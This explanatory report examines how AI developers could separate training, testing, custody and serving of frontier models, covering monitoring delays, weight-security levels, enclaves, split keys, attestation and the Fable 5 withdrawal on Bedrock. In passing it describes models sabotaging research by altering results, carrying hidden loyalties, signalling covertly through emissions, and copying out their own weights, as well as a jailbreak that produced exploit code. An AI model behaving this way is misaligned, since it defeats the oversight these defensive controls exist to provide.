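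A company can stop its AI quickly only if it detects the problem quickly, and detection may take much longer than the halt itself. According to Help Net Security, in June 2026 OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and reviews arrived about 30 minutes after a session. Anthropic's staff read about thirty summaries a week from a layered system of automated checks. At both companies, a warning could arrive after other staff had accepted the AI's code. OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring since then.

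For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The training unit is one of the first users of a new model, so a hidden fault could damage the model's successor before anyone has finished testing the new model. Transformer gives the example of a model that sabotages research by altering numbers or burying inconvenient results.

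The wait would not slow AI progress much, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, delayed it by 126 days. These figures come from one model of a very uncertain process. They also don't count what testers might find during a 14-day wait, which matters more for internal separation.

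*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capabilities research, which must wait 14 days for access to a new model. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt, and outsiders can't easily check where the company draws the line. The objection is fair because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. A separate serving unit would help by blocking capabilities researchers' accounts from the new model during the wait and logging every exemption, but someone independent would still need to read the log.

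Anthropic has also moved closer to separate custody. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Isolation helps prevent theft whether or not the company changes how it decides on releases.

### Outside assessors on the inside

Both companies have brought in outsiders who could do some of the assurance work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them across the industry. In its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

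Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September 2026, but the arrangements announced in November are more limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

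The restriction on conversations matters most for insider risks. An employee who suspects a manager of tampering with a model is unlikely to raise it if the company has to join the discussion. The restriction matters less for Apollo's study of whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, because Apollo can investigate much of that using checkpoints, training records and its own tests. These assessors therefore strengthen OpenAI's defences against harmful action by the model much more than its defences against theft or a dishonest executive.

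In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect, which makes giving outsiders full access expensive and awkward. An internal assurance unit avoids part of this problem because its members are employees. Its weakness is that the company pays its members and can dismiss them.

### Does it matter if everyone answers to one chief executive?

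The main objection to internal separation is that all the units work for the same person. The chief executive may be able to choose their heads, cut their budgets, merge them or order them to cooperate. Approvals from four units aren't independent if one person can dismiss all four signatories. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends.

Even if all the units report to the same chief executive, separating them means that the executive needs more people to go along with an order. How much this helps depends on the order. An order to release a model two weeks early is probably lawful, and most managers will accept that such decisions belong to the chief executive. If the executive asks for a secret copy of the weights or a hidden loyalty, many employees would refuse, and one who reported it could end the plan. Internal separation therefore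 protects much better against secret wrongdoing at the top than against open haste. To prevent haste, someone whom the chief executive cannot dismiss must have the power to refuse.

A company can restrict executives' technical access even where they have formal authority over the work. A chief executive has no practical need to copy weights or change training code, so the company can withhold that access. The executive would then have to ask someone else to act, and that person could refuse or report the request. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. An executive could still order staff to remove the controls, but that order would itself be unusual and visible.

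Another reply is that separation leaves a record of overrides. When one team trains, tests and releases a model, an override may be only a remark in a meeting. If the custodian needs a signed release record, the override has to be in writing, with a name and date. This could discourage a leader who expects the board, a court or a regulator to read the record later, but not if the leader can edit it or nobody outside the leader's control reads it. The company could automatically send copies to the board and outside assessors, and protect employees who report missing entries.

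Automation weakens the separation between units. Transformer reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If AI systems also do most of the work of the custodian and the assurance unit, fewer people have to agree to a bad order and fewer can report it. If all the units use the same model, a single hidden loyalty or blind spot could affect every check. Forethought argues that different human teams should control different stages of development even after AI can do all of the work. Using another developer's model for some of the checks would also help, though the company would have to show sensitive material to a rival's system.

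### What the safety team loses by moving away

Separation can also leave testers with less information. Builders know which experiments failed, which results surprised them and which shortcuts they took, and much of this never gets into formal documents. Von Arx says that employees help assessors find their blind spots, which is why the limits on conversations at OpenAI worry her. A safety team that has its own building and managers and sees only formal reports might also struggle to find its blind spots.

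Problems are also easier to fix when testers work closely with developers. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house testing lets developers find weaknesses during training and correct them before deployment. A separate unit that sees only the finished model can reject it, but by then fixing it may take weeks and the pressure to approve it will be greater.

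But people who work closely with builders may adopt their view of the evidence. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe a version of this in code review. When an AI agent submits code with an explanation, even skilled human reviewers tend to accept the explanation. A safety tester who begins with the training team's account of a strange result could make the same mistake. Testers can reduce this danger by running their own tests and writing down their conclusions before reading the builders' explanation.

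The company can keep some safety employees in the training unit and put others in an independent assurance unit that still works closely with it. Researchers who choose training data or design scoring have to stay in the training unit, since their work is part of making the model. The assurance unit can be small, with staff whose pay and promotion depend on the board. Its staff can still sit near the people building the model, read the same message channels and open the same checkpoints during training. This arrangement costs more, because the two groups will sometimes run similar tests and few people have the skills for either job.

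Transfers between the units would spread those skills. The engineers whom Anthropic moved out of capabilities work should give its safety and security teams a better understanding of how the company builds its models. That knowledge will become outdated as methods change, so the company would need to keep transferring people. Someone who has just left the training unit should not approve a model they helped to build. They may also hesitate to block a former manager's project if they expect to return to that unit soon. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and an internal assurance unit would need similar rules.

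## How can custody of the weights be taken out of the hands of those who use them?

A rule that only the custodian may copy the weights does little if the engineers who run the model can copy them anyway. To separate custody from use, a company has to build the restriction into its networks, encryption keys and chips, so that the people who train and serve a model can use the weights without being able to copy them. How strong these restrictions need to be depends on who might try to get around them.

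### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND defined five security levels according to the most capable attackers that a system at each level could be expected to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and security tests by outsiders |
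| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, and several approvals for each full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Separate machines for the weights, with hardware limits on the data that can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for models in production use |

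SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, so it is where custody and use begin to separate. Even authorised researchers can no longer read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working:

- They can call a few functions that the security team has checked. For reinforcement learning, one function would send data through the model and return the results of its last layer. Another would take the error in those results and pass it back through the model.
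- They can run any code they like on a server that lets out only a trickle of data.
- They can work freely on isolated computers in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

Checking the functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight could be called repeatedly to extract the whole model. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals would fail the check because they need full access to the weights.

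RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code behind the output limit, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

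They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific controls against 31 kinds of attack and estimates that a developer could introduce them in six to 12 months.

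### Weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the top level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, data centre companies and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

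The design has an outer network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, though it can link several of the company's sites over encrypted lines. Inside it are weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the most dangerous models. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, inference and research on the model's internals. Researchers elsewhere on the outer network send in requests and get results back.

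An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so AI researchers cannot write code there as they usually do, by trying a command and adjusting it. To keep research moving, the draft allows untested code in the outer network, inside confined environments with few privileges. For example, a model in the enclave could write an experiment and a machine outside would run it, so faulty or malicious code in the experiment would have no direct access to the weights.

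Each enclave must sit in a single building. Nobody may be alone with the machines, and anyone without the highest of five internal clearance levels needs an escort. The weight custodians hold that clearance, and at least one of them must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Metal enclosures around the racks block radio signals, because spies can recover information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to control those emissions to communicate secretly.

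This design suits a model that the developer keeps for its own use. The public can't reach any part of the outer network, so a company that also sold access to the model would need another copy on less isolated machines, and a thief could target that copy. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. A company that depends on selling access would gain much less from an enclave.

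### How long would it take to steal the file?

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while its answers are short. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the enclave, so that answers get out but extracting the weights would take years. The limit should be built into the hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more, so that it holds even if attackers control the software undetected.

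Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, the whole file leaves in 200,000 seconds, about 2.3 days. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a much lower limit but gives no figure. It lists the right threshold as an open question, to be settled by the size of the model and the likely attackers. RAND's 2024 study does offer figures, as rough suggestions:

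| Limit on data leaving | Time to take 2 terabytes | Time to take 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 5% of the file a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |

The last column matters because a thief does not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy of this model would fill 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of specialised parts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is 125 gigabytes. RAND therefore recommends setting the limit as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. For this model, a 5% limit would allow 10 gigabytes a year instead of 100.

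Oddly, RAND's SL5 figure is looser than its SL4 figure for a file of this size. The two would be equal only for a 12-terabyte model. But at SL5 several people must also approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and they should rarely give that approval. The SL3 figure is the strictest but covers only the server where researchers run their own code.

These limits would make it very hard to serve the public. With the SL4 limit, the 2-terabyte model could send out about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 800 tokens a second, enough for eight people at 100 tokens a second each. The company could run many small installations, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled several could take a different part of the file from each.

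RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, much depends on the use, since a small research group could work within such a limit but a service with millions of users could not.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The method would stop working if dangerous models became small enough to be copied out within the allowance. It is also weaker against someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers, because the enclave is meant to let answers out.

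### Training across several sites

Output limits are a particular problem for training runs split between data centres in different places. In a common method, each site processes different data and calculates a small adjustment to every weight. The sites then combine their adjustments and continue from the same updated model. Without compression, a full set of adjustments is about as large as the weights, so a single exchange for a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months at 50 gigabytes a month. A training run needs many such exchanges.

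Thiergart and colleagues do not allow direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, so anything above the output limit has to travel on encrypted disks. They speculate that several sites could do reinforcement learning and exchange their adjustments by disk once a day. Reinforcement learning may suit this schedule better than most forms of training, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, which each site can do alone. Nobody knows how much worse the resulting model would be, and they concede in the draft that training across sites may prove infeasible.

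The rule is based on doubt about whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If further analysis showed that such lines were safe enough, the task force could relax the rule. Otherwise, a developer at SL5 would have to fit each large training run into one building or accept long delays. Rivals that had not moved to SL5 would face neither problem, which gives every developer a reason to put off the move.

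### What a second approver adds

Output limits slow a secret theft but do not help if someone with authority orders a copy, so copying also needs more than one person's approval.

Suppose an approver has a 1% chance of letting an improper copy go ahead, because they are corrupt, under threat or have lost control of their account. If two approvers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

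Now suppose both work for the same company, and there is a 0.5% chance that a manager who can dismiss them orders both to approve. Each approver still has a 1% chance of failing, but half of that comes from the shared manager. The chance that both fail is the 0.5% from the manager plus about 0.0025% from separate failures coinciding, or about one in 199. Adding the second approver therefore about halves the risk, whereas adding an independent one would cut it by a factor of 100.

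| Chance of a cause that affects both | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 925 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 199 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |

If two approvers report to the same manager, adding a third under that manager would barely change the result, because the manager could pressure all three. Replacing one of the original two with someone from another organisation would help far more, because the manager cannot dismiss that person, and this is the best argument for an outside custodian.

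Two approvers who work for different employers can still share weaknesses. If both log in through the same system, an attacker who takes over that system can act as both of them. Relying on the same AI model to check requests creates the same kind of weakness. Both approvers may also believe a false explanation from the person who wants the copy.

A delay can help where approvers share a weakness. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the software that controls access to the weights. An attacker who has broken into several employees' computers then cannot propose and approve a change overnight, and other staff have time to notice the attempt. The American government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on also recommends rotating approvers, which makes it harder for two of them to collude over a long period.

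### Splitting a key

If software only records that two people have approved, whoever controls the software can skip the check. A company can instead encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that no single person has enough information to decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues list split keys as one way to enforce joint approval. The best-known method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, is based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

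A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, so 15 becomes 4. Suppose the key is 7 and three people should each get a share, with any two able to recover the key. The computer picks a random slope, here 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The key is the height of the line at *x* = 0, and the shares are its heights at the next three points:

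- At *x* = 1, the height is 11, which becomes 0.
- At *x* = 2, the height is 15, which becomes 4.
- At *x* = 3, the height is 19, which becomes 8.

Suppose the people with the shares for *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 combine them. The height rises from 0 to 8 over two steps, so the slope is 4. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the key.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The person whose share is 4 knows that the line passes through 4 at *x* = 2. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 2, and a key of 1 would fit with a slope of 7, because 1 + 14 = 15, which becomes 4. Every possible key from 0 to 10 has exactly one slope that fits, so all 11 remain equally likely. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is not in the share. Real keys work the same way with much larger numbers, and a curve replaces the line when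 recovery should take three or more people.

The protection from splitting a key depends partly on who holds the shares. If the head of training, the head of serving and an outside custodian each hold one share, and any two shares recover the key, the two employees can recover it without the outsider. To give the outsider a veto, the company would have to require the outsider's share every time the key is recovered. The outsider could then block legitimate work, and losing that share would make the weights unreadable unless the outsider had a backup.

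A split key also stops protecting the weights once someone uses it. The shares have to be combined on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can save the complete key or the decrypted weights. Before the holders send their shares, they therefore need a way to know what the computer will do.

### Releasing a key only to approved machines

Some chips can provide that evidence. They create a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents other software on the machine cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that such an environment encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which software is running in the protected area, a process called attestation.

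NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the mistrust that confidential computing is supposed to resolve. The model's owner fears that the company running the machines will steal the weights. That company fears that the owner's software will attack its machines, and the customer fears that either will read its data. With attestation, a separate service called a key broker can hold the key that decrypts the weights and release it only to a machine that proves it is running the agreed software.

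In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for this purpose called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The model's builder signs a list of the conditions under which the weights may be decrypted.
2. A machine that wants to run the model asks the key broker for a challenge, a value that it can use only once. This prevents it from replaying an old proof.
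3. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the conditions require it, sign a statement that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for receiving the reply.
4. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine and recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that running program can open it. If anything differs, the machine gets no key.

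OPAQUE says it carried out this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration provides much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the machine in one ordinary program, with made-up certificates and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the logic of the exchange but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. OPAQUE calls the release a developer preview, and a company would have to test it on its own hardware before relying on it.

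A more basic weakness is that attestation depends on a secret signing key inside the chip. An attacker who extracts that key can sign a false statement that the broker cannot distinguish from a true one. Researchers have documented physical attacks that do this. Attestation is therefore strongest when the custodian also controls access to the building, and weakest when a customer holds the weights and has unsupervised access to the machine.

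Current chips also fall short of what SL5 would need. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a weakness in that processor could expose the weights. Commercial designs also don't stop someone from combining permitted operations to extract data, as with the function that returns one weight at a time. Designers could make the chip accept only an approved sequence of operations, or merge the operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked as a whole. Chips take years to design, so developers would have to ask for such features long before they need them.

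Someone also has to guard the broker. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a key that is created inside the protected area and never leaves it. A broker that sends keys to many machines does not meet that condition, and a thief who broke into the broker could decrypt any copy of the weights.

Whoever writes the broker's conditions decides which machines and software are approved. OPAQUE designed its standard for model builders who want to protect their weights from customers, so the builder writes the conditions and can approve whatever it likes. The same technology would restrain the builder only if an outside custodian, such as a specialist company or a public body, ran the broker and had to agree to every change in the conditions.

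### What a custodian cannot judge

A custodian has to let the weights be used, however well it guards them. According to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, running a model requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights because the machine performs arithmetic on the actual numbers. Training also needs the weights, since it changes them. A custodian can therefore decide who gets a copy and which machines may start the model, but cannot judge each use after that.

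Suppose a custodian releases the key so that staff can use a new model for a day, and an employee asks the model to find weaknesses in a program. The program might belong to the employee's own company or to a hospital the employee wants to attack. In both cases the custodian sees the same weights, the same approved software and a small amount of text going out. To tell the cases apart, someone has to read the request and know something about the employee's work. A custodian that did this for every request would become a second monitoring team with access to a lot of confidential material.

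The custodian can still set useful conditions. It can make the filters and logging software part of the approved program, so that a server without them never gets the key. It can make the key expire each night, so that the server must request it again. It can also approve ten machines instead of ten thousand, which limits how much harm anyone could do with the model in a day. These conditions ensure that a filter is running, but not that it catches dangerous requests.

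Judging training is harder because the weights change constantly, so the custodian has no approved fingerprint to compare them with until a new checkpoint has passed its tests. The custodian can insist on signed training software, but someone could still plant a hidden loyalty through the training data. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to screen all outside data for such attacks, but they acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect attacks by sophisticated opponents.

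Separate custody would make it harder for a model to secretly copy out its own weights. But a model can also cause harm without moving its weights, by sending commands to other computers over the internet. A network with no outside connection would block those commands, whoever has custody.

An outsider can at least check which model produced an answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that proves a particular reply came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. It can then attach a proof to any reply, which anyone can check against the commitment. This would let an assessor without access to the servers confirm that customers are getting the model that passed the tests.

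The proofs still take a lot of computing. Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, and found that a reply with a proof took about 72 times as much computing as an ordinary one. Spot checks would be feasible, since proving one reply in every thousand would add about 7% to the computing needed to serve the model. The assessor would have to choose which replies to check after the company had sent them, because otherwise the company could use the approved model only when it expected a check. A proof also gives no information about other copies of the weights, or about whether the reply was safe.

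### Escrow and proof of retention

A developer might destroy or replace weights that others still need. Investigators might need the exact model that caused an accident, and customers might need a model to keep working after its developer goes bankrupt. The traditional solution is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and hands it over only when agreed conditions are met.

The effect of escrow depends on what the escrow agent holds. An agent with a full copy of the weights and the key to decrypt it can give investigators a working model whatever the developer does, but it becomes another target for thieves and needs security as good as the developer's. An agent with an encrypted copy and no key is a much less attractive target, but the copy is useless if the developer destroys the key. An agent that holds only a necessary share of the key can stop the developer from decrypting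 the stored weights on its own, but the developer can still delete them.

If the aim is only to ensure that the developer keeps a model, nobody else needs a copy. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders currently have to take such a promise on trust. Under one proposal, the developer would register a fingerprint of the weights file when it archives the model, then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the file.

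To test whether the developer still has the file, the checker divides it into blocks and asks about a random selection each time, so the developer cannot prepare the answers in advance. Asking for the fingerprint again would prove nothing, because the developer could save the fingerprint and delete the file. If the developer had lost 1% of the blocks, a check of 460 random blocks would miss the loss about 1% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 460 is roughly 0.01. Instead of sending the selected blocks, the developer can combine them into a short answer that the checker can verify without learning any of the weights.

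Storing a file of several terabytes costs only a few hundred dollars a year, or perhaps $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. The method also avoids the main danger of escrow, because it creates no new copy for anyone to steal.

The proof shows only that the developer has kept the file it registered. A developer could register a file full of zeros and preserve it for decades. An independent auditor would have to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to the model that customers used, perhaps by running the archived file and comparing its outputs with recorded ones. A developer cannot prove in the same way that it has deleted a file, because keeping a hidden copy would not change any answer the developer gives.

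## What happens when another company serves the model?

Cloud companies already hold working copies of frontier models that other firms trained. The best-documented case is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Bedrock separates serving from training, but the trainer still has custody of the weights, because Anthropic keeps its own copies in addition to those AWS holds.

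### Who can reach what on Bedrock

AWS groups its data centres into Regions, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" in each Region for every developer whose models it offers. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. When a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a complete copy of the developer's inference and training software in that account and runs the model there.

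Anthropic's staff cannot read what Bedrock customers ask or what Claude answers. They also cannot secretly change a model AWS is already running, because they would have to deliver a new version. This protects customers against a dishonest Anthropic employee, unless that employee tampered with the model before delivery.

Anthropic and AWS both describe Bedrock as having "zero operator access". In Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, this means that Anthropic's personnel cannot reach the machines that run the model. AWS uses the term to describe how it secures customers' data. Some AWS engineers could have access to the weights without breaking either promise.

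Customers who prefer to deal with Anthropic can instead use Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles billing and logins (AWS, 2026). A developer can therefore rent machines from a cloud company and still serve the model itself.

Until June 2026, AWS did not look closely at Bedrock traffic either. According to an early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers labelled harmful content, but AWS did not store requests or answers and no person reviewed them. AWS could share the classifiers' statistics with developers, so Anthropic might have learned that suspicious requests were increasing, but not what they contained.

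### Anthropic asks for 30 days of records

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with exceptional hacking abilities. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic required all requests and answers for both versions to be kept for 30 days, with human review. In its launch post, AWS told Bedrock customers that they had to agree to share this data with Anthropic and that the data would leave AWS's security boundary.

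Bedrock enforces the rule through a setting that lets each customer choose how much retention and sharing to allow. Each model has a minimum, and Bedrock rejects requests from customers whose setting falls below it. In June, Fable 5 required the setting that allowed sharing with the developer, while customers could still use Opus 4.8 with no retention.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries to jailbreak a model, or get it to do what its safeguards should prevent, by sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Espionage or extortion campaigns may also become visible only when someone compares many requests.

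An attacker can make more attempts before being banned if several cloud companies serve the same model and each sees only its own traffic. Suppose each variation of an attack has a 1% chance of working, and a monitoring team bans an attacker after 100 attempts. If one company serves the model, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding before the ban. If three do, the attacker can make 100 attempts at each, and the chance of success rises to 95%. A trainer that received records from all three could connect the attempts.

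Records also help the trainer repair its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that retention had real drawbacks with customers, but said it helped the company research and counter jailbreaks. A developer that never sees a successful attack can't use it to improve its next filter.

### Why customers objected

Many companies had chosen Bedrock because Anthropic could not see their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and model developers, and that without this neutrality it was Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Anthropic became another company handling the customer's data, so regulated firms had to amend contracts and reconsider the legal basis for each use.

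InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes users with more specific problems. One worked with health data and had the necessary privacy agreement with AWS, but not with Anthropic. Another, in Germany, called the change a deal breaker. Farris warned European customers that American authorities could demand the data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a US law that applies to data American companies hold abroad. That objection is weaker than the others because AWS is also an American company.

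AWS introduced the sharing option at the same time as the models, so security teams had no time to prepare. A single command could change the setting for a whole account. AWS had a way for organisations to block the change, but according to Farris, it had not published the instructions when it announced the models.

The companies also gave different accounts of where the data would go. AWS said the data would leave AWS's boundary, while Anthropic's support page said Bedrock data would stay in AWS. Farris suggested both could be true if AWS stored the records and Anthropic's reviewers read them there. For a customer with secrets to protect, who can read the records matters more than where they are stored.

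This launch gives no evidence that having another company serve the model slows a premature release. AWS published its post within minutes of Anthropic's announcement, which Farris attributed to a fear of looking left behind. A cloud company that competes to offer the newest models has its own reason to release them quickly.

### The June withdrawal

Amazon did become a check on Anthropic two days later, though in a less orderly way. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. *How Amazon and the White House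 ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) instead says that Amazon called officials to share its report.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and had the models offline by 10 pm.

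Anthropic could switch the models off on its own platforms, but it had to ask AWS to do so on Bedrock. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to end access for all users in all Regions, as Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported that day. AWS suspended the models on Bedrock.

This was an easy test of a recall because the request followed a government order and Amazon itself had reported the problem. A developer with private doubts about a model might get a slower response from a serving company whose customers depended on it. The contract would need to specify how quickly the serving company must act and whether it can ask for evidence first. Ending access also leaves the serving company with a copy of the weights, and it can't prove that it has deleted that copy any more than a developer can.

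The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it would restore Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day and on the cloud companies' platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model answered a test on Bedrock on 1 July, although attempts through another Bedrock interface failed in all five Regions tried.

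Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A company that serves the model has to start using a fix like this before it protects that company's customers. When several companies serve a model, an attacker can keep using an old jailbreak at whichever one is slowest to update.

### Was Amazon a useful check?

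Amazon had skilled testers and reported the fault even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. That counts in favour of involving a second company. But Amazon's testers did not need custody of the weights to find a jailbreak, since an ordinary customer could have sent the same prompts.

The jailbreak also seems to have been less serious than the government's response implied. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

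The confusion arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed score depends on how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. A company serving the model could use such a score to decide whether to report a fault to the developer or to the government.

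### AWS takes over the monitoring

By early November, AWS was doing the monitoring that Anthropic had wanted the data for. According to the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from that time, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically with classifiers. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag, and AWS does not share the records with Anthropic. By 23 November, AWS's *Data retention* listed the June sharing option as a legacy setting and described sharing content with developers as "not supported today".

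| Date in 2026 | Records AWS or Anthropic keeps | People who may review them | Does Anthropic get the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June, earlier Claude models | None | Nobody | No |
| 9 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All traffic, for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | Yes, under the launch terms |
| Late November, Fable models | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's reviewers | No |

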